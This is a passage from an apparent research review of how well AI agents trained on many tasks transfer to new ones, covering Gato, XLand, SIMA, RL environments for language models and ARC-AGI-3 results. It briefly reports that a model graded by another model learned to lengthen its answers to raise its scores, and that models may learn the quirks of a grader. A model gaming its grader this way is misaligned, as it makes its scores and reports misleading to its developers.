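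Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. This supports premise 2, that one model can learn many skills together, at least if moderate competence is enough. But Gato matched or beat the average human on only 23 Atari games, whereas a network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games beat the average human on 44. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they think a bigger network might do better. Atari also made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so Gato may have had too little practice at those games.

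To test transfer, they held back four tasks. Gato was supposed to learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but a useful demonstration didn't fit into its memory of 1,024 tokens. They therefore trained a smaller version of Gato further on demonstrations of each task, and compared it with copies that had less pretraining or none. The results were mixed:

- **Swinging up a pole on a cart, and a robot assembly task:** Pretraining on everything worked best. For the assembly task, pretraining on text and images alone was worse than no pretraining.
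- **Collecting apples in a 3D world:** Pretraining on other tasks from the same 3D world was enough, and the remaining data added nothing.
- **Atari boxing:** A network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any pretrained one, possibly because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

The closest any of these results came to zero-shot transfer was a test in which Gato used a robot arm to stack blocks of new shapes without extra training. It succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with one set of shapes and 66.5% with another, about as often as a system that only stacked blocks. The robot had always put the red block on the blue one, so it needed further training, with 500 human demonstrations, to put blue on green. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network that learned from those demonstrations alone. Its earlier training had clearly helped it learn a closely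 related task faster.

### How XLand generates its tasks

A year before Gato, another DeepMind team had taken nearly the opposite approach. Instead of collecting hundreds of tasks from unrelated sources, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated millions from a single set of rules. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D playground with ramps, raised floors and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each task combines three things:

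- **A world:** the layout of the floors and the starting positions of the objects and players.
- **A game:** a goal for each player, made by joining simple relations with "and", "or" and "not". The relations are being near, on, holding or seeing something. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or else to stand near a yellow sphere while an opponent is in view.
- **Other players:** one or two, usually controlled by other trained agents.

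About 200 relations are available, enough for more than 10¹⁸ goals. An attempt lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step in which it satisfies its goal. It receives a first-person view and a description of the goal, but never its score.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore ran each task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random before using it for training. It kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent reliably beat that player but seldom scored high. In one example, the random player has to average less than 5 points, and the agent has to beat it by at least 2 points in all ten attempts without ever scoring more than 450.

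These thresholds also changed. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent outperformed another across the whole range of test tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. This resembled the forum proposal's search on a small scale, but it varied the training settings, not the network's design. The team ran the process for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the previous generation's best agent.

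In a test of the later stages, removing task selection cut performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%, so a very large supply of tasks was not enough by itself.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps, equivalent to roughly 850 years of continuous play.

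### What the XLand agents managed

The best final agent scored at least one point on 95% of new tasks from the generator. Nearly all the rest were impossible even for a person, such as making an opponent pick something up. But one point out of 900 is a very low threshold. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level, but that level came from earlier agents and doesn't measure human performance.

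A more informative test used 42 tasks designed by people, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, none of which the agent had played in training. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900, or 65%. Stooke and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of further training raised the average score on a selection of these tasks from 39% to 77%. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks.

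In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a ledge with no ramp, a situation excluded from the training worlds. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind concedes that behaviour like this, which resembles tool use, often seems accidental. The agent had a general habit of rearranging things until it recognised that it had reached its goal, which is useful in a world where mistakes do no harm.

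The agent failed other tasks completely. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and couldn't get out, because no training world had contained a place without an exit. It could sometimes build one ramp but failed when it needed several. In another task, it had to get a second player onto a particular floor. The second player would follow the agent anywhere, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never experimented enough to discover this. After 30 minutes of training on an easy version of the task, it succeeded.

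The games that people designed were more like the agent's training than their names suggest. The agent had never played hide and seek, but it had often needed to keep another player in view while that player pursued some other goal. The physics, controls and objects were also the same as in training. This is near transfer, in which familiar parts are combined in new ways, much like the skills in Arora and Goyal's theory. The agent failed when the chasm changed what could happen in the world, as one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' argument for varying the rules.

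### AdA and hidden rules

XLand's successor, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), did vary the rules, by adding reactions between objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The environment can hide these rules from the agent, AdA, which then has to discover them by experiment. AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task and remembers earlier trials, but its weights don't change.

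On over 80% of held-out tasks, AdA's scores rose with more trials. It improved about as quickly as human players on 30 tasks designed by people, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Only the first trial counts as zero-shot transfer. The later improvement is fast learning, which matters more under a definition of intelligence like Chollet's.

AdA also tests breadth fairly directly. Bauer and colleagues trained agents of the same size on a pool of either 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds × 50,000 games) or 25 billion (50,000 × 500,000). Agents trained on the bigger pool did better on new tasks, and the larger network benefited more. They suspect that larger networks overfit more easily to a small pool, which would fit Raventós and colleagues' finding that a larger transformer needed more tasks before it stopped memorising. However, the same generator produced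 both pools, so the extra tasks added variety only within XLand's limits.

Those limits showed in a task where AdA had to use one object to move another. Humans could do it but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. *Kinetix* (2024) reports a similar limit in an agent trained on randomly generated physics puzzles, which could not make two standard simulated robots hop or walk zero-shot. After some training on these robots, it learned to control both competently, which agents trained from scratch did not manage consistently.

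### From one commercial game to another

Commercial video games differ from one another much more than XLand's games do. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent trained on recordings of people playing in several 3D environments, including Goat Simulator 3 and the space exploration game No Man's Sky. SIMA receives the screen image and a short written instruction, and it operates the keyboard and mouse. Most of its tasks take less than about ten seconds.

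The team then ran a test very close to the proposer's game 101. They trained separate agents on all the environments except one and tested each agent on the environment left out of its training. For comparison, they trained specialists on a single environment each. In some environments the agent new to the game matched or beat the specialist, though the two were usually good at different things. The new agent could walk to a place or pick up an object of a given colour, and it benefited from the convention that the left mouse button grabs or uses things in most games. The specialist was better at skills specific to its game.

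The cleanest result comes from Goat Simulator 3, where the agent that hadn't trained on the game did about as well as the specialist. It is the cleanest because, in some of the other environments, the first agent's pretrained vision components had already processed images from the game being tested. But there was relatively little Goat Simulator 3 data, which made the specialist easier to match.

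An agent trained on all the environments, including the test environment, beat the specialists by 67% on average. Sharing one set of weights helped here, unlike in Gato's Atari results. SIMA still succeeded only 34% of the time on a set of No Man's Sky tasks, compared with 60% for experienced players.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language and image model. The team trained it on human play and then by RL on tasks that a program could check. They tested it on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA (a Viking survival game from 2024). In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while the first SIMA could complete only two, gathering dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in each game.

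People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level. The comparison favors the agent, because people more often failed by running out of time, and they learned how a game worked within two or three tasks.

Neither game was entirely new to SIMA 2. Gemini had trained on data from the web, which has a lot of material about Minecraft. ASKA is probably too recent to be in that data, but SIMA 2 had trained on Valheim, another survival game with a Norse setting.

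SIMA 2 needed game training in addition to Gemini's existing knowledge. Without that training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the ten environments SIMA 2 trained in, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%.

The team also gave SIMA 2 exams, which comes close to testing the forum sceptic's claim that chess practice would not raise a model's law school entrance score. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on coding, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions than the same Gemini model without game training. The team considers these losses modest because this kind of training can destroy a model's ability to converse, but the transfer ratio from games to exams was still negative. The model was small and learned mouse and keyboard movements, so the result provides little evidence about practice on written tasks.

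SIMA 2 improved at the game ASKA without human demonstrations. A Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. It eventually passed the success mark of 50 on every task in a fixed set. This method could save developers from writing a grader for each new game, though it isn't zero-shot transfer.

### Robots with new objects and new tasks

Robot models increasingly resemble SIMA 2. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands, and it usually starts from a pretrained language and image model. Earlier robot agents needed a lot of help with new tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) covers 253 tasks, but its developers used 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real task they fine-tuned it on.

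A more recent model, π0.5, has shown promising results making beds, cleaning and sorting objects in homes and other uncontrolled settings, according to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026). The same paper cites tests in which models of this type performed substantially worse when researchers added distracting objects, altered objects unrelated to the task, or changed the lighting or camera position. Since none of these changes alters the task, the models seem to have relied partly on incidental details, like the Procgen agents trained on too few levels.

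Completely new tasks are harder still. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24% success on tasks it had not trained on, some of which involved no objects or movements similar to those in its training tasks. It turned off a light, closed a microwave and put rubbish in a bin, but failed to turn on an oven, put an umbrella in a stand or close a laptop. Its success rate on trained tasks ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting a square peg, so novelty can't fully explain the failures.

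The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies new combinations of scenes, objects and actions as the hardest case for these models. XLand's agents handled new combinations well, but they trained on millions of generated tasks, whereas demonstrations on real robots are slow and costly to collect.

### Breadth, shared rules and inherited knowledge

Transfer seems to have depended most on whether new tasks shared rules with the training tasks. Gato's tasks were far more varied than XLand's, yet its pretraining helped only when some of it resembled the new task. XLand's agents could handle hundreds of new games because all of them had the same physics and the same few relations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects also differed in training method and in how they tested transfer. But the failures support the explanation, since the chasm and the object that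 AdA had to use as a tool both required something that training had almost or entirely left out.

Training on a wider range of tasks helps when the tasks share rules, and the clearest evidence is AdA's improvement with a larger task pool. Knowledge from a pretrained model makes up for some differences between worlds. The first SIMA had trained on instructions about campfires but had trouble finding one in ASKA, where campfires looked different. SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, spotted one in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found it. Much of the improvement is probably due to Gemini, but SIMA 2 also had RL training, unlike the first SIMA.

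Premise 3 therefore holds up fairly well for new tasks that follow familiar rules, and a pretrained model starts out knowing more of those rules. The agents also had an easier job than players of ARC-AGI-3, who have to work out the goal themselves. These results don't support premise 4, which requires improvement to carry over to distant kinds of work. The only agent that went from games to exams did worse on the exams.

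## Language models trained by reward on many scored tasks

SIMA 2 did worse on exams after its game training, but that training was in moving a mouse and pressing keys. Most of the scored tasks that laboratories use involve text, code and office software, and a language model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. Broad practice should therefore be most likely to help with untrained tasks here.

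Barnett and colleagues predicted in June 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) in thousands of diverse environments would produce models that can handle many tasks without separate tuning, as training on enough text had done with GPT-3. They called this change the "GPT-3 moment for RL". In their view, RL was where language modelling had been just before GPT-3, because developers tuned each model on a few narrow tasks and its new abilities broke down outside the conditions of its training.

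Barnett and colleagues predicted that models would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks from a few examples, which is a weaker ability than zero-shot transfer. They argued by analogy with GPT-3 and ran no experiment, and their company, Mechanize, builds training environments. The analogy is imperfect because GPT-3's training text contained demonstrations of many of the tasks people later gave it, whereas the new environments are supposed to help with tasks that nobody has built an environment for.

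### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues, whose 400 puzzle environments generate and check their own problems, tested the effect of breadth directly. They set aside 50 environments at random, with 50 problems from each as a test. From the rest they built four training sets, each containing the one before:

- **1 environment:** multiplication.
- **4 environments:** the same plus division, sorting and a number game.
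- **16 environments:** 12 more, including finding the shortest path through a network.
- **256 environments:** 240 more, including Sudoku, integration and Minesweeper.

They trained four models on each set with otherwise identical settings. For all four, every larger set gave higher accuracy on the held-out environments. The multiplication environment can generate unlimited new problems, so the models trained on it alone had plenty of examples but no variety. This is good evidence for premise 3, though the models were small. Three had 1.5 billion weights, as many as GPT-2 in 2019, and the other had 7 billion.

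The held-out puzzles were also similar to the trained ones. The largest training set included sorting with one stack, and the test included sorting with two. One version of Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, was in the training set and another was in the test. Splitting a single collection at random will usually produce such pairs. All 400 environments are short written problems that the model must solve without running programs. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting better at long calculations by hand.

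In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested transfer to tasks less like the puzzles. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and following instructions, until it stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by only 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on the 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised the score by 3.37 points, over 20 times as much per GPU-hour.

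The model had already been trained on mathematics and coding, so the result shows that practice on unfamiliar tasks can improve old skills after the usual practice has stopped helping. The training also differed in more than breadth, since the environments supplied fresh problems and made them harder as the model improved. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the range of difficulty in the 256 environments, the models did worse, even though the range included every level the models had reached when the difficulty was adjusted.

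A fairer comparison used a model with no earlier RL training in reasoning. One copy trained on the 400 environments and another on 103,000 mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It also roughly matched the other copy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, although Zeng and colleagues had not designed the environments for any particular benchmark.

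### When the rules and controls change

An agent in a simulated shop or house has to learn what it can do there as well as how to reason. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model in each of five text environments, then tested every copy in all five. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for a model with 7 billion weights.

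| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, a copy gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. For a model with 3 billion weights, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points, a ratio of about 0.07. Training transferred much better to harder tasks within the same environment. The larger model improved by 60.1 points on hard shopping tasks after training only on easy ones.

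The exceptions suggest that habits learned in one environment can carry over to another, where they may help or hurt. Training with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training in BabyAI lowered the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. Few gains carried over to ALFWorld, which gives little help to a model that hasn't trained in it because the response to every invalid command is "Nothing happens".

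These results fit the forum sceptic's reply about chess, but they have the same limitation, because each copy trained in a single environment. Xi and colleagues also trained copies in two environments, one after the other, and tested them on the remaining three. Two environments are still very few, and the results mostly followed the single-environment pattern. Copies that trained in WebShop and then in one of three others gained 10 to 16 points on TextCraft, while copies that trained in TextCraft and then in an environment other than ALFWorld did worse on ALFWorld.

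Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training a different model, with 8 billion weights, on one task could reduce its success on another. Training in WebShop raised its success there by 23.6 points, but its success in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Its success in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, hardly changed. The transfer ratio was about −0.31.

They then compared the environments and found that Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, did the least damage. Both give the model a lot of text to read at each step and require many steps. Realism didn't seem to matter, since ALFWorld's household chores did more damage than Sokoban's abstract grid. With only four environments, though, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

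Liu and colleagues therefore tested one of the two properties directly. They added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read in about half of the rollouts. They used a version of the model that had first been trained to imitate recorded play in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The table shows its success rates in three other environments before and after RL in WebShop.

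| Tested in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with irrelevant text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 21.9% | 17.0% | 25.8% |
| Sokoban | 14.1% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| SciWorld | 18.0% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

The extra text helped in all three, but only performance on ALFWorld ended above its starting level. The text helped much less when the model trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban instead.

Written reasoning also affected transfer. The model gained 60.7 points on Sokoban when it trained there without writing out its reasoning, compared with 35.7 points when it trained with reasoning. But the version without reasoning then succeeded in only 9.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 20.0% for the version with reasoning, and it also did worse in the other two environments. A developer choosing by Sokoban score alone would have picked the version that transferred less.

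### Simulated workplaces

The business software that laboratories increasingly want models to use has more consistent controls. A model usually operates it by calling functions, such as one that looks up an order, and each function has a written description. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, in a simulated customer support department with 23 tools and over 2,500 records, such as customers and orders. Its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, about level with the 36.86% that *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), another version of the same paper, reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

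Those tasks were new examples from the same department, so the improvement isn't transfer. Surge AI, which made the environment, points out that a model may learn quirks of an environment's tools or grader, and that held-out tasks from that environment have the same quirks.

The model also improved on three outside benchmarks, by 4.5 points on calling several functions at once, 7.4 on retail customer service and 6.8 on a varied set of software tools. The average gain is 6.2 points, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.55. This ratio is far higher than in Xi and colleagues' experiments, but the new tasks were closer to the trained ones, since all three involve calling functions and one is customer service again. GLM 4.6 is also much larger than their models. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable.

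Two other studies varied the number of tool-using environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three small models trained on 50, 75 and then 85 environments and improved each time. The paper describes diminishing returns, but a smaller gain was to be expected from the last step, which added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. In a similar test in *EnvScaler* (2026), models trained only by imitating examples, without RL. They improved most with the first 20 environments and more slowly after that. Training on the environments most similar to the test in subject and tools worked about as well as training on the least similar. The models may mainly have been learning general habits that are useful in any environment that works through function calls, such as checking a record before changing it.

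The quality of simulated training tasks can matter more than their number. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) describes twelve simulated applications that Microsoft used to train a model with 9 billion weights, with a much larger model as its teacher. The trained model's average score over fourteen sets of tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. But training on shallow simulations lowered its success rate on real websites from 80% to 75%. Training on detailed simulations of the same kinds of site raised it from 80% to 85% in one case and from 48% to 65% in another. Training on thousands of crude simulations could therefore make a model worse at the real tasks.

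### From code to mathematics, and from mathematics to conversation

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on one of two sets of 20,000 coding problems. In the first set, every problem asked for a program that fits some example inputs and outputs. In the second, 5,000 problems did, and the other 15,000 were split equally among three tasks: predicting a program's output, working out which input had produced a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

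The mixed version did better on mathematics, which neither version had trained on. On a coding benchmark, it solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt but more within ten attempts. Increasing the number of ordinary coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 improved neither subject much. Sancaktar et al. and Zeng et al. therefore agree that adding new kinds of problems helps more than adding problems of the same kind. But the model already knew mathematics from pretraining, so the coding practice may only have made it reason more carefully.

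Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects. According to a summary in Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, RL on mathematics improved results in a wide range of other fields, and imitating worked solutions improved them much less. Liu and colleagues add that the tasks needed only a single answer. The models didn't have to cope with a new set of actions, which may be why this result is so much better than the one from WebShop.

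In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, a Tencent team tried to train models to reason about open-ended requests such as writing and casual conversation. When the team trained only on such requests, with a model grading the answers, step-by-step reasoning rarely appeared. Instead, the answers got longer, which raised their scores. The team then mixed about 36,000 of these requests with about 304,000 mathematics and science questions, and penalised answers that were much longer than the reasoning behind them. The models began to reason about the open-ended requests too.

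This suggests that reliable graders in one field can help training in another, which is useful for skills that are hard to score. But the open-ended requests were part of the training, so they don't count as untrained tasks.

### Interference between tasks

Premise 2 fails if improving one skill damages another. For each task, the training program calculates a direction in which to change the weights, called a gradient. If g_A and g_B are the directions that raise the scores on tasks A and B fastest, a small step of size η for task A changes the score on B by about

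η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying the two directions weight by weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, g_A is (3, 1), g_B is (−1, 2) and η is 0.1. The sum is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a step that raises A's score by 1.0 lowers B's by 0.1. A step for B alone would raise B's score by 0.5. If the program adds the two directions, A gains 0.9 and B gains 0.4, so both skills still improve, but each more slowly than it would alone.

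In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built each environment in two versions, one with pictures and one with the same information as text. To measure the damage from shared training, they compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on all of them. In text, the specialists averaged 70.4 and the shared model 69.5. With pictures, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2, and the gradients conflicted more often. The task rules were identical, so reading the pictures must have caused the extra interference. Premise 2 looks safe for text on this evidence.

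Zhu and colleagues also increased the number of picture environments up to 200 while keeping total compute fixed, and performance fluctuated. They then chose 30 of the 200 that together required all 72 abilities they had identified, avoiding environments that were too alike or had conflicting gradients. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion weights on held-out environments.

| Training | Tasks with one step | Tasks with several steps |
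| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen for variety and low conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The 30 chosen environments gave a transfer ratio of about 0.29 on one-step tasks. When Zhu and colleagues stopped checking for conflicting gradients, almost all of the improvement on held-out environments disappeared. This parallels the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which the variety of training tasks matters more than their number. Because the budget was fixed, using 200 environments left less training for each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had too little. The result therefore doesn't show that 200 environments are too many.

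Xi and colleagues found little sign that training on tasks one after another does more harm than mixing them, although in principle it could, since the model stops practicing earlier skills. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, their model scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than a copy trained only there, and its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them.

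Liu and colleagues saw more forgetting, and found that earlier practice protects some skills but can make the loss of others more likely. After RL on Sokoban, their original model's success in WebShop fell by 56% of its starting level. In a second version, which had first imitated recorded play from WebShop and two other environments, it fell by only 11%. Sokoban was not among those three environments, and after RL in WebShop the second version's success in Sokoban dropped by 36%, while the original's rose slightly. So a developer who wants to keep a skill may have to include it in training, which is an argument for covering many skills.

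Another way to limit interference is to train separate specialists and merge them. If they all started from the same model, a developer can average their weights or add up the weight changes from each training run. A developer can also collect the specialists' successful attempts and train one model to imitate them, as Reed and colleagues did with Gato. Training the specialists separately keeps conflicts between tasks from disrupting the RL stage and lets different teams work in parallel.

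But the merged model must still fit every skill into one set of weights, and Gato did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. The specialists also can't learn from one another during training. Merging is therefore a good way to cover many tasks, but it helps little on tasks that none of the specialists could do.

### Does RL add skills or bring them out?

A model learns nothing from a task it never passes, so RL might only make it reliable at things it could already do after pretraining, which would limit transfer.

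Researchers investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 5% per attempt, its pass@64 is about 96%. If RL raises p to 50%, pass@1 rises by 45 points but pass@64 by only 4. If the model learns to solve a problem it could never solve before, both rise. When pass@1 rises and pass@64 doesn't, either RL has mostly improved the model's chances on problems it already solved sometimes, or the model has lost the ability to solve about as many problems as it has learned to solve.

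That is the pattern in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which compares two models before and after RL on six benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights | 37.9% | 51.0% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| 14 billion weights | 37.7% | 54.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

A measure of the variety in the models' first calculations also fell, by 30% for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a stronger result, that with enough attempts the original models solved more problems than the versions trained by RL.

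*ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite. It describes training for much longer and on a wider range of problems, and reports that the trained model could solve some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt. Both results may be right for their own experiments, since a short run on mathematics problems gives a model less opportunity to learn anything new. Sancaktar and colleagues' result also suggests that variety helps, because training on their mixed set of coding problems increased the number of problems solved within ten attempts.

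New skills could also come from combining old ones. For example, a model that can reverse a word and double its last letter could do both in turn, changing "cat" to "tac" and then to "tacc". In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations like these, then used RL to train it on combinations of them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. The experiment is artificial, but it supports Arora and Goyal's idea that a model can combine skills in ways it didn't see in training.

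Training on gradually harder tasks is another route, because learning each level prepares a model for the next. After 400 training steps in Zeng and colleagues' environments, the models were still at the lowest difficulty level in some environments but had climbed twelve levels in others. In the sorting environment, twelve levels only lengthen the lists from 3 numbers to about 9, which requires more care but no new method.

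Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, that is very useful on tasks nobody can score. A developer with a grader could run the original model 64 times and keep an answer that passes, but without a grader there is no automatic way to tell which of the 64 answers is right, so the model has to do well on its first attempt. This kind of transfer can't go beyond the abilities the model gained in pretraining, however. It could help a great deal with law, which has been written about extensively, and much less with a trade whose methods hardly anyone has written down.

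## How current models do on games they have never seen

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of small puzzle games without instructions, are the closest existing test of the forum proposer's game 101. They were invented for the test and never published, so a model can't have read about them. The best score on them rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around the model.

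### The older puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

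AI systems have nearly caught up on both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. One entry, a network trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, about a twentieth of GPT-2's size, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Specialised practice therefore helps a lot on these puzzles, which fits the foundation's suspicion that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar ones.

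### What a player faces

In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find out what the puzzle is. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

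A small in-house studio made all 135 games by hand. It published 25 as a demonstration and deliberately gave the 110 hidden games different and harder mechanics. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" hidden games, accepting a small risk of leaks because the games are sent to the developers' servers. The other 55 are for the contest, where entries run offline.

The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions. The benchmark includes only games that at least two people finished, which favours people over models because games that no one could finish were excluded.

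### How the score works

A model's score for a level depends on how many moves it needed compared with people:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of moves the model made, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. Suppose h is 20. A model that also takes 20 moves scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times h, when the level would be worth 4%. A model that needs only 10 moves gets a small bonus. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper allows a score of up to 132% for a level, but the text gives the limit as 115%.

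Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that plays the first four levels as efficiently as people but never completes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people on each scores 25%. No game can score above 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

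A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model won half the games. An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Why models failed in the spring

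Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch in March with 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, which rebuilt a biology toolkit for MirrorCode, scored 0.18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

The foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the last two models to find out why they failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common problem was identifying what a key did without turning this into a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy the pattern on the screen.

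Other failures occurred because the models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Transfer hurt performance here, much as it did when Xi and colleagues trained a model in BabyAI and its shopping scores fell.

A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

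### From 8% to 100% in four months

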